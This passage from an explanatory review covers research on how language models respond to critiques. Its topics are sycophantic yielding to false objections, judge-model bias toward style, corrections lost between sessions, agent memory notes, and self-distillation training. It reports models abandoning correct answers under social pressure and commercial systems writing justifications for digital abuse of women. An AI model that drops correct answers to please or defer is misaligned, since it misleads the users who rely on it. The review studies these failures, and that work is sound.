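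Valid and invalid critiques also need to match in tone, source and position. On questions that the model otherwise almost never missed, Ni found that an assertive bare note (a false note with no argument) raised the error rate by 16 points more than a hedged one. Attributing the note to an authority, such as a professor, added about 10 points compared with attributing it to another participant. A bare note did the most harm just before the model answered, with an error rate of 22 percent. A note with a false argument did the most harm before the question, with an error rate of 67 percent. Adding a few irrelevant sentences about bakeries or soup made a bare note 4 to 7 points less harmful. If the valid critiques in a test are confident and detailed while the invalid ones are short and hesitant, a model could appear to judge their content when it is only responding to their style.

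#### When it is reasonable to yield

A model that gives up a right answer has not necessarily reasoned badly. It doesn't know which answers are right, so it has to weigh an objection as evidence. Bayes' rule describes how:

odds of being wrong after the objection = odds before × L

where L is how many times more likely this objection is if the answer is wrong than if it is right.

Suppose a model is 70 percent sure of its answer, so the odds that it is wrong are 3 to 7. A careful reviewer raises a specific objection nine times as often against wrong answers as against right ones. The odds become 27 to 7, or about a 79 percent chance that the answer is wrong, and the model should change it. The reviewer will sometimes be mistaken and the model will lose a right answer, but changing is still the better bet. An objection from somebody who objects to everything doesn't change the odds, so the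 model should stay at 70 percent.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use the same standard, judging a change by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. A good argument also deserves weight because the model can check its steps instead of relying on the speaker's reputation. But if the model yields to a false argument containing an error it could have found, it has failed to check the argument, even if it isn't deferring to the speaker. A test should therefore report results for bare and argued critiques separately.

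Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models yield to please the user. They gave four frontier models questions along with a wrong answer attributed to various sources. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than they followed the user. When the user and a trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the reply made little difference. A wish for the user's approval can't easily explain these results, although the models did follow an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

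If deference is partly an excess of a useful ability, reducing it may damage that ability. In a comparison where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 accepted 21 percent of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78 percent. Even when suggestions came from credible sources, Opus 5 accepted only 27 percent, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. These averages mix right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show which model is better at telling them apart, but they do show that a model can defer rarely because it is generally reluctant to change its answers. When the researchers removed a small set of weights that supported deference in open models, those models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

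*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in training. The paper distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a right answer under pressure, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Before any training, Llama-3.2-3B yielded in 74 percent of cases and updated in 64 percent, while Qwen3-8B yielded in 17 percent and updated in 54 percent. The pressure message named a particular wrong answer, so Tran's results suggest that some of this yielding may have been a response to that answer and not to the pressure.

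Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On a fact-checking task, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 33 points, but it also cut its updating by 49 to 54 points. Training on both goals together reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The two skills therefore don't conflict completely, but a model that yields less after training hasn't necessarily become better at judging critiques.

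### The grader

All the comparisons so far assume that someone can tell whether an answer improved. For open-ended answers, researchers often use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares answers. A judge can distort a comparison even when training hasn't taught the model being judged to optimize for its grader's approval, a problem that a later section describes.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between the revision made with feedback and the one made without it. To measure how often Gemini chose wrongly, they selected cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, so Gemini should always have preferred that revision.

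| Revisions by | Type of feedback | Cases | Judge preferred the revision that fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted faults | 205 | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted faults | 574 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real user feedback | 215 | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real user feedback | 274 | 54.0% |

For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of planted faults, the judge failed to pick the better answer in 45 percent of cases. In most of those it chose the answer that still contained the fault, and in the rest it declared a tie. On the full set of real conversations, it preferred the model's revisions without feedback by 55 to 32 percent, even though they had fixed fewer problems. An experimenter who relied on the judge would have concluded that user feedback made the revisions worse.

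The judge could detect the planted fault when it was the only difference between two answers, choosing the original at least 96 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell when the answers also differed in other ways. Feedback led to more content changes, such as corrected facts or logic, while revision without feedback led to relatively more changes to tone, length and formatting. The researchers conclude that the judge is biased towards these stylistic edits.

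A further test supports that reading. Gemini 3 Flash first revised a faulty answer without feedback, so that it could polish the text, and then revised it again either with or without feedback. The judge still preferred the answers revised twice without feedback, by 57 to 29 percent. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge chose that version 34 percent of the time.

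If the judge is similar to the model it is judging, it may also share that model's blind spots and fail to detect when a fault has been fixed. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose correctly in 88 percent of the cases where it could fix the fault itself without feedback, but in only 72 percent of those where it had needed feedback. Some of this gap could arise because some faults are harder both to fix and to judge.

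These error rates depend on another grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro also decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, although for planted faults it could see the explanation of the fix. Human annotators checked a sample of these decisions, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real user feedback. Raw agreement can be fairly high even when kappa is low, if one verdict is much more common than the other. If chance alone would produce 74 percent agreement, 80 percent observed agreement gives a kappa of about 0.23. Even so, 0.24 is weak support for the figures from real conversations, including the fix rates of 89 and 70 percent. The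 results for planted faults are much better supported. Nobody checked the judge's choices between pairs of revisions against human choices, because the annotators found the long answers too hard to compare.

For some tasks, fixed rules can replace the judge. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts with an exact number of words, required words in certain positions, or limits on sentence length. The same program wrote the feedback and graded the result, so style couldn't influence the score. Copying the feedback was little help either, since repeating "remove seven words" doesn't remove them. Within eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

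Because better first drafts could explain such differences, the researchers also had pairs of models revise identical drafts to meet an exact word count. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76 to 85 percent of cases, while the three models paired with it succeeded in 8 to 34 percent. So the models did differ in how well they revised, but this comparison had no control without feedback, so it can't show how much the program's messages helped each one.

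Rule-based checks can also miss errors. A word count doesn't measure whether the text still makes sense. Tran's scoring program looked for the correct answer anywhere in the reply, so it would accept "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the correct answer was Hopper. When a language model scored Mistral-7B's full replies instead, the measured share of persistent errors repaired by a plainly stated correct answer fell from 72 to 55 percent.

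## What remains when the critique leaves the context

A delayed post-test gives human learners time to forget, but a frozen model doesn't change with time. A later test is harder for a model only if its input or weights have changed.

### What counts as a delay for a model

| What comes between the critique and the test | Is the critique still in the context? | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
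| More text in the same conversation | Yes | Whether the model still applies the critique after other material |
| A summary that replaces the conversation | Only if the summary kept it | Whether the summary preserved the critique, and whether the model applies it in that form |
| A fresh session | No | What the weights do on their own |
| Further training | No | Whether an earlier change in the weights survives |

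Choi and colleagues found that models take up fewer corrections late in a long exchange. This finding belongs in the first row because the models failed to use corrections that were still in the context.

Summaries can lose a correction. *AMBER* (2026) compares two web agents, models that operate a browser. One only adds to its memory, while the other, MemAgent, rewrites its memory as it goes. In one task, both tried an invalid command for emptying a text field and recorded the error. The agent that kept the record never tried the command again. MemAgent tried it once more while the record was still there, then overwrote the record with a line stating only that the field had been cleared. It issued the command eight times in all, and the loss of the correction can explain only the repetitions after the overwrite. This is a single chosen case, so it doesn't show how often summaries cause such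 errors.

With a frozen model, a fresh-session test mainly checks that neither stored notes nor a new model version has affected the answers.

### Repaired in one session, repeated in the next

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) reports fresh-session tests of six commercial systems, run on the day of the critique and again seven days later. Each system received 1,600 prompts asking for a short first-person message justifying digital abuse of a woman, such as monitoring her location, and the right response was to refuse. Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash refused fewer than 1 percent of the prompts. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1 percent and gave 142 harmful answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6 percent and gave 54.

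The researchers answered each harmful output with the same critique. They explained that the response justified a violation of consent, told the model not to write such justifications, listed what to do instead, and added that the behaviour might be illegal under a European Union directive. All six systems then corrected every harmful output within the session.

The standard for that perfect score was lenient. Lyu and colleagues counted a repair when the model acknowledged the harm and aligned with the critique, which had already described the response they wanted. They also never objected to an acceptable answer, so the score could reflect either good judgement or deference.

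They then put the original prompts to the systems again in fresh sessions, without the critique.

| System | Harmful answers in the first round | Harmful again the same day | Harmful again seven days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 52 (96.3%) | 54 (100%) |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 142 | 137 (96.5%) | 140 (98.6%) |
| The other four systems | 6,377 | At least 99% | At least 99% |

The figures for Claude and ChatGPT are measured counts. For the other four systems the paper gives only the lower bound.

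The paper also reports rates for the full set of 1,600 prompts, such as 3.25 percent for Claude on the same day, but these are partly inferred. Lyu and colleagues did not retest the 1,546 prompts that Claude had refused or the 1,458 that ChatGPT had refused. They assumed that the systems would refuse them again, because a correction in one session cannot affect an independent one. The table's caption gives 1,600 prompts per model at each time point, so a reader could easily mistake the inferred rates for measurements.

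Their reason for the assumption is true but doesn't fully justify it. A system that samples its answers may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, and each prompt was run only once in the first round. If 1 percent of the prompts Claude refused had produced a harmful answer on a second try, the same-day rate would have been about 4.2 percent.

The harmful answers predictably returned, since nothing carried the critique into the fresh sessions. The retest is still useful because it shows that the first harmful answers were not flukes. If they had been, most would have disappeared on a second try, even without a critique.

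The systems corrected every error after critique, then repeated 96 percent of them once the conversation had closed. This relapse shows that the corrections had existed only in the context of that conversation, but it doesn't show whether the systems had understood them. In another condition, the researchers placed a short preamble before the request, citing the directive and stating that outputs supporting digital abuse would count as harmful. The systems refused 1,918 of 1,920 such prompts, including nearly all of those sent to the four systems that had hardly refused anything before. All six could therefore apply the rule when it was in their context.

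The study reports no test of the preamble on harmless requests, so the systems may have refused because of the legal warning, without distinguishing abuse from an ordinary message to a partner.

### What changes inside the model during a conversation

A correction that disappears with the context may still have changed more than the model's wording while it was there. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They studied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Unlike the weights, activations change with the context.

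The main experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave it yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They completed each question once with "yes" and once with "no" and recorded the model's activations at the answer. They then fitted a classifier to find a direction in the activations that separated true answers from false ones. That direction might have tracked the answer the conversation called for instead of the true one, so they also fitted the classifier on examples where the user had asked for the opposite of the truth.

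Let φ(q, a) be the classifier's score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the true answer and a⁻ the false one. The researchers summed the differences over all the questions:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

If a question's true answer scores 2 and its false answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative total means that the activations for false answers fall on the side where those for true answers used to be.

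Lampinen and colleagues then replayed a scripted conversation in which the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin turned negative for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Gemma's accuracy fell from 77.8 percent to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 percent on the general ones.

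The researchers then added an exchange in which the user tells the assistant that it has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its responses. The assistant criticises its earlier answers with examples. This moved the margin for chakra questions substantially back towards the true answers, although it stayed below zero. The margin for general questions also shrank, which the researchers had not expected, but accuracy on them remained at 94.8 percent. Because the self-critique was scripted, the experiment shows how Gemma's activations respond to such a text, but doesn't show that Gemma could have found the faults itself.

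A few lines of criticism can therefore change how the model processes later questions on the topic, but only while the criticism remains in the context. Without the conversation, the same weights produce the original activations again.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the shifts as role-play. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Clearly fictional stories had a much weaker effect. On this reading, the closing self-critique cues the role of a critic, and a different text could cue another role just as quickly.

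The evidence comes from a small number of conversations. The researchers also measured the activations after the answer was in the text, so these measurements can't show that this direction causes the model's answers. The direction may not mean the same thing late in a conversation as in the short prompts used to find it. A negative margin is therefore weak evidence that the model has come to believe something false.

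### Do errors recur when an agent keeps notes?

Stored notes can bring a correction into a new session, but task success is a poor measure of whether they prevent the old error, because an agent can repeat the error, recover and still complete the task. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) uses a stricter measure for simulated household agents, counting a recurrence whenever an agent repeats an action that its own history should have ruled out, such as opening a drawer already known to be unusable.

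Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026) report the most favourable result in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*. At Microsoft, they turned accepted code review comments into rules that coding agents loaded at the start of every session. They tracked nine kinds of error and found no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures".

There was no comparison group, and the figure of 74 overstates the evidence. The figures match a count of the sessions that came after each new rule, out of 11 sessions. Only four of those sessions were mainly for writing code, and others involved reviewing code or investigating incidents. An agent can't register a web client wrongly in a session where it never registers one.

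Controlled tests find many more recurrences. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected one user's corrections of a coding agent, for example for leaving temporary files behind. They built 19 new tasks with 29 checks on whether the agent followed the user's preferences, and averaged the results over six models.

| How the earlier corrections reached the agent | Checks passed |
|---|---|
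| Not at all | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a memory system that retrieves related notes | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task, in the context | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in the context | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, plus a program that checks whether the agent follows them | 70.1% |

The agents met almost a third of the preferences without any notes, so only the part of each score above that baseline can be credited to the notes. Even with every rule in the context, they failed 45 percent of the checks. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. The checking program helped, but part of that gain came from the program itself, which works more by supervising the agents than by helping them remember.

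How often errors recur also depends on the task. In a larger experiment, simulated users corrected the agents during a learning period. The researchers then froze the notes and set new tasks without corrections. GPT-5.6 Sol with TellOnce violated a preference in 39.2 percent of rounds on ClawArena, where agents work with changing information, and in 12.6 percent of travel-planning questions. Without memory, the rates were 100 percent on ClawArena and 56.2 percent on travel planning.

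Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, tested whether notes about a failed attempt help an agent retry the same task, where they might be expected to help most. The study used 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs in Python programs. Retries with no record of the failure fixed 29.8 percent. Retries with a transcript, a self-written lesson or a digest of the test results did 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points better, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The lesson did no better than the transcript it summarised.

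A lesson can also be wrong. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that had to collect results spread over several pages. It followed a note to continue until a page held fewer items than the page limit, a lesson it had derived in many separate episodes. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the real default was 5. When it saw five items on the first page, it applied the note faithfully and concluded that there were no more, which made it fail a task it had passed without notes.

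### Failed retrieval and failed application

When a model repeats an old error despite a stored correction, the software may not have put the correction into the context, or the model may not have acted on it. *MemFail* (2026) gives an example of the first problem. A memory system has stored that Amara writes to her childhood teacher only from her hometown, but it retrieves a vaguer note about "certain visits to places". The model then can't tell whether she would write from a distant resort, however well it reasons.

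Logging what the model receives makes it possible to distinguish a failure to retrieve a note from a failure to use it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved notes contained the correct value in 55 episodes. The agent acted on that value in 30 of them and did not in the other 25, even though retrieval had succeeded.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested recall and behaviour separately, using 1,000 user preferences and personal facts. For a user with a pollen allergy, they asked the system in one test whether the user had any allergies. In the other, they asked it to plan a spring picnic, and the request didn't mention the allergy. Even the best of the 16 systems acted on only about two thirds of what it could recall.

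The researchers then took 722 cases in which Mem0, running on GPT-4o mini, had passed the recall test but failed the behaviour test. First they put the original conversation passage into the context. If the model acted correctly, they attributed the failure to retrieval. If it still failed, they stated the preference outright. If the model then succeeded, they attributed the failure to comprehension, because it had not extracted the preference from the passage. If it failed again, they attributed the failure to application, because it could not apply even a plain statement. Retrieval accounted for 30.7 percent of the failures, comprehension for 53.0 percent and application for 16.2 percent.

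A critique usually states what its writer wants, so the closest comparison is with preferences that users stated explicitly. Retrieval was the largest cause of failure for those preferences, at 48.7 percent. These shares are approximate because the researchers chose cases that had already failed, some of which might have passed after any change to the prompt.

Correcting the agent in conversation may also fail to remove a bad note from its memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested what happens when a user retracts a claim that an agent may have saved. For an agent called Hermes, a retraction in conversation lowered the failure rate on later related tasks only from 36.3 to 33.6 percent, while explicit edits to the memory lowered it to 30.3 percent.

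### Has a model with notes learned?

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty describe their rules file as "persistent cross-session learning without weight updates". They argue for it on practical grounds, saying that the team no longer has to repeat a correction, that anyone can read or amend the rule, and that a rule added through one coding tool takes effect immediately in another.

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*. They argue that notes and similar additions "change how a fixed policy is invoked, not what it has learned", where the policy is the model that chooses the agent's actions. Without the notes, the model is no more capable than it was before.

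The transfer between tools supports both views. It shows that the correction is useful beyond the session that produced it, but also that the file carries the correction, since an uncorrected agent benefits as soon as it loads the file. As with other stored notes, the correction is kept in the product rather than in the model, even if the model applies the rule sensibly to cases the file doesn't mention.

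Storing a lesson in weights doesn't fully settle whether a model has learned it, as Kansal and colleagues' system shows. The system stores each lesson in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged model. The model first tries each task without an adapter, and the software attaches one only if that attempt fails. Of the mistakes that the system had fixed once, it solved 67.3 percent in all three encounters, compared with 42.9 percent for plain retries. But each encounter allowed two attempts, so the model could repeat the old mistake on every first attempt and still count as having avoided it. The adapter also has to be retrieved, as a note does, and without it the old behaviour returns.

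## How training moves a critique into the weights

To make a correction hold in a fresh session with no notes, a developer has to train the model. Training on critiques aims to find new weights W₁ such that answers y sampled from P(y | x; W₁), given only the prompt x, are about as good as those sampled from P(y | c, x; W₀), where the original model also has the critique c. The method is attractive because the model can often produce the better answers itself once it has the critique, so nobody has to write them.

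### Fine-tuning on revised answers

The simplest approach is to collect revised answers and train on them. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) did this with summaries of Reddit posts. Paid annotators read a model's summary and described its most important shortcoming. The model wrote five revisions from this feedback and judged which one best incorporated it. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on the chosen revisions. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a set of examples, which makes the text in them more probable. The input here was only the post, not the first summary or the feedback, so the model learned to write first drafts that resembled revisions.

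After training on 5,000 revisions, the model summarised 698 posts it had not trained on. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3 percent of the time, compared with 27.3 percent for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. Using unseen posts makes this a real test, but the 4-point gap is small given the standard error of 1.7 points on each figure.

It's also unclear how much of the gap comes from the feedback. On another set of posts, evaluators preferred revisions made with feedback to the original summaries 63.9 percent of the time, but they preferred revisions made without feedback almost as often (59.4 percent). Revisions made without feedback fixed the fault that the annotator had named in 30.8 percent of cases, compared with 49.6 percent for revisions made with feedback. Scheurer and colleagues compared their model only with models trained on original or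 human-written summaries, not with one trained on revisions made without feedback, so some of the four-point gain may come from revising the summaries, with or without feedback.

Fine-tuning of this kind also trains on every word of the revision, although the critique may have concerned only two of them.

### Self-distillation, one token at a time

In distillation, developers train a "student" model to reproduce the next-token probabilities of a better "teacher" model. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its context. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this idea in a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which they published in January 2026. It works as follows:

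1. The model writes an answer to a task.
2. Something outside the model supplies feedback, such as the error message from running its code.
3. The model goes through its original answer again with the feedback in its context. It doesn't write a new answer. At each position, it computes how probable every possible next token would be, given the feedback.
4. Training changes the weights so that the probabilities without the feedback move towards the probabilities with it.

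In the paper's example, a user asks for a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, writes one that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the context, most of the answer stays about as probable as before, but the tokens that set the end of the range become less probable. The feedback contained no code, so the model located the fault itself. However, the original request didn't exclude n, so training on this exchange risks teaching the model one user's reading of an ambiguous request.

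The quantity that training reduces is

L(W) = Σₜ KL( P(· | x, y₍<t₎; W) ‖ P(· | c, x, y₍<t₎; W̄) )

- x is the task, c is the feedback, and y is the answer that the model wrote without it.
- y₍<t₎ is the part of that answer before position t, and the sum runs over all positions.
- P(· | …) is the full list of probabilities for the next token. The first list is the student's and the second is the teacher's.
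- W is the set of weights that training changes. W̄ has the same values but stays fixed during each update. Otherwise training could reduce L by making the teacher ignore the feedback.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another: KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the two lists are identical.

Suppose the model has written "Turnout rose by 10" in an election summary, and only two continuations are possible, "percentage points" and "percent". For simplicity, treat each as one token. Without the critique, the model gives "percentage points" a probability of 0.2 and "percent" 0.8. With the critique in view, it gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Using natural logarithms, this position contributes

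0.2 × log(0.2/0.7) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) ≈ −0.25 + 0.78 = 0.53

to the sum. If training raises the student's probability for "percentage points" from 0.2 to 0.5, the contribution falls to 0.09, and at 0.7 it reaches zero.

The direction of the update depends on the sign of the log ratio of the two probabilities. The log ratio is log(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25 for "percentage points" and log(0.3/0.8) ≈ −0.98 for "percent", so the update makes "percentage points" more likely and "percent" less likely. Where the critique makes no difference, the log ratio is close to zero and the update is small.

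Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well, usually gives much coarser guidance. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to a task, and every token in an answer gets the same credit: the answer's score minus the group's average. If two of eight summaries are right, the average is 0.25. Tokens in the right summaries each get 0.75, and tokens in the wrong ones each get −0.25, even in sentences without errors. If all eight are wrong, every token gets zero and the model learns nothing. With self-distillation, the model can still learn from eight failures if the feedback moves the probabilities in a useful direction.

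In practice, SDPO differs slightly from the formula. It uses a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, and the teacher's weights follow the student's slowly, because training eventually became unstable when both always had the same weights.

### What the teacher had in view

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Without feedback in its context, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 percent of them before training, 41.2 percent after GRPO and 48.8 percent after SDPO. The researchers also tried a method close to Scheurer and colleagues', fine-tuning the model on successful answers it had written with the feedback in its context. The model then solved 42.7 percent, so rescoring the original answers worked better than imitating corrected ones.

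Error messages were only part of what the teacher had. If another of the model's attempts at the same problem had passed, the teacher's context included that solution as well. In somewhat shorter runs, the researchers separated the two:

| In the teacher's context | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 32.5% | 39.9% |
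| A successful attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |

The feedback contributes to the result, but the successful attempts account for much of it. In the last row, the trained model without any help outperformed the original model with both kinds of help. This is possible because the teacher improves along with the student.

Self-distillation depends on how well a model can already use feedback, so it is less suitable for small models. SDPO's advantage over GRPO was slight for the smallest Qwen3 models, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

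### First attempts and new tasks

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, published in February 2026 by Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses critiques in ordinary language instead of error messages. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The aim was to maximise

J(π) = E[ R(x, y) ], where y comes from π(· | x)

Here π is the model, R is the score of an answer, and E is the average over tasks and answers. The critique may guide training, but it does not appear in this expression, which counts only the model's first attempt, made without the critique.

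Song and colleagues tested two methods. The first is a form of self-distillation in which the model writes a complete revision y₁ after the critique. Training then makes that revision more or less probable as a first answer to the original task, in proportion to

A = R(x, y₁) − b

where b is the average score of the model's first attempts. If one first attempt in four was right, b is 0.25, so a correct revision gets 0.75 and a failed one gets −0.25.

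The obvious alternative, subtracting the average score of the revisions, works badly when critiques are good. Suppose 95 percent of revisions are right and the model writes eight for each task. All eight will be right on about two thirds of tasks. On those tasks every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing, even if all its first attempts were wrong.

The second method, feedback modeling, supplements reinforcement learning by also training the model to predict the critique from the task and the answer. The table shows accuracy on first attempts, except in the last row, where a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

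| Test | Before training | GRPO without critiques | GRPO with critique and revision | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles about liars) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
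| WritingBench, after training on stories | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The runs in the middle column are especially relevant to whether a model learns from critique or only complies with it. In those runs, the model practised revising with the critique in its context and earned rewards for both attempts. On two of the three puzzle tasks, its first attempts were no better than if it had never received a critique. On Binary Matrix they were much better, so practice in revising can sometimes improve first attempts, but a developer can't count on it.

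A model's first attempt at a problem resembles a new text by a language learner, because the model writes it from scratch without seeing the critique. But the comparison holds only if the problem is also new. If the test repeats the training problems, the model may have memorized their solutions, and its success is closer to that of Karim's students, who rewrote the same story after he took the corrections away.

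This limits what SDPO's best-known result can show. Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 programming problems, using error messages as feedback. Training used a random half of the software tests, and the final evaluation used all of them. A model therefore couldn't succeed just by satisfying the tests it had trained on, but the result doesn't show how it would do on new problems. The same paper also reports experiments on science and the use of software tools, with separate test questions. There SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6 percent across two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. But in those runs the teacher was given a successful attempt instead of a critique, so they don't show whether learning from critique carries over to new problems.

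Song and colleagues come closer to combining the two. Their largest gains are on puzzles that closely resemble the training puzzles. In mathematics, they trained on one collection of problems and tested on another, and self-distillation beat the better of the two GRPO baselines by only 2 points on MATH500. The writing model was trained only on stories but also improved on other kinds of writing. The gains in mathematics and writing may be smaller because the tests are less like the training tasks, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

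The researchers also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The model learned less from these sentences, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was nearly 30 times the size of the model and may have supplied knowledge that the smaller model lacked. The results don't show that a critic of similar ability would have helped as much.

### Raw errors and written explanations

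An error message often shows that something went wrong without identifying the decision that caused it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* that self-distillation gained little from such messages when the model made only one attempt at each problem and so had no successful second attempt to use as an example.

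In one study, the model wrote an explanation of each failure and collected general lessons in a running "playbook". Both went into the teacher's context but not the student's. In one task, the model writes programs in a small specialised language to check whether a tape contains a given pattern. After training with a version of SDPO, Qwen3-4B solved 0.6 percent of 132 held-out problems. When the teacher also had the explanations and the playbook during training, Qwen3-4B solved 35.8 percent.

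The full system also stored any successful answers it found, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. But in a separate test on tagging financial terms, the researchers added only the explanations and the playbook, and the model did better with one attempt per problem than it did with ordinary SDPO and eight attempts per problem.

This is good evidence that written explanations of faults can improve a model's unaided answers to new problems of the same kind. But the model wrote those explanations itself, from accurate but terse feedback, so this doesn't show whether a critic's explanations would work equally well.

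### When moving towards a better teacher lowers the score

Training can pull a student towards a better teacher without improving the student. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, June 2026) proves this with a counterexample that has three possible answers, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities below are invented to show how it works.

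| Answer | Score | Student | Teacher | Student after a small KL step | Student after a small step straight towards the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 2% | 60% | 3.4% | 7.8% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 40.4% | 45.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 48% | 39% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| Average score | | 0.27 | 0.605 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The teacher is much better than the student on average and gives the bad answer less often. Yet after a step that reduces the KL divergence, the student gives the bad answer more often than before.

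In an idealised version of the update, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

student × (teacher / student)^η

where η is the size of the step, here 0.1. The mediocre answer is 50 times as probable for the student as for the teacher, so the step multiplies its probability by 0.68. The excellent answer's probability grows by a factor of 1.41, but from only 2 percent. The bad answer's factor is 0.98, because student and teacher nearly agree about it. The three results now add up to less than 100 percent, and scaling them back up gives most of the freed probability to the bad answer, which was already common.

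If the student copied this teacher perfectly, its score would reach 0.605. But the average is only 0.24 halfway along this path, so stopping training early could leave the student worse than it started. In real training, the teacher also changes as the student does, so the student may never match it.

Agrawal and colleagues found another problem in how methods such as SDPO assign credit. These methods compare student and teacher at each token, given the text so far, and don't trace later disagreements back to the choice that led to them. Suppose a summary opens by promising to give every change as a percentage, but the student and teacher don't disagree until three sentences later. Training will adjust the later sentences but may leave the opening unchanged. In a two-step example from the paper, this training settles at an average score of 1/3, while training that traces the disagreement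 back reaches 2/5.

The paper's own method, DistIL, addresses both problems by using a different loss, forward cross-entropy, which moves the student's probabilities straight towards the teacher's, as in the last column. Each step then raises the average score if the teacher is better. The proof of this assumes very small steps, a fixed set of partial answers and a student whose weights can represent the required change.

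In held-out science tests with Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1 percent after five hours of training and SDPO averaged 73.0 percent. The difference was similar for Olmo3-7B. DistIL changes both the loss and the assignment of credit, so these comparisons don't show which change matters more. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 47.5 percent, so SDPO evidently helped a great deal despite lacking the guarantee. The counterexample shows that a better teacher doesn't ensure improvement, but such failures may be uncommon.

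### The prompt-only baseline

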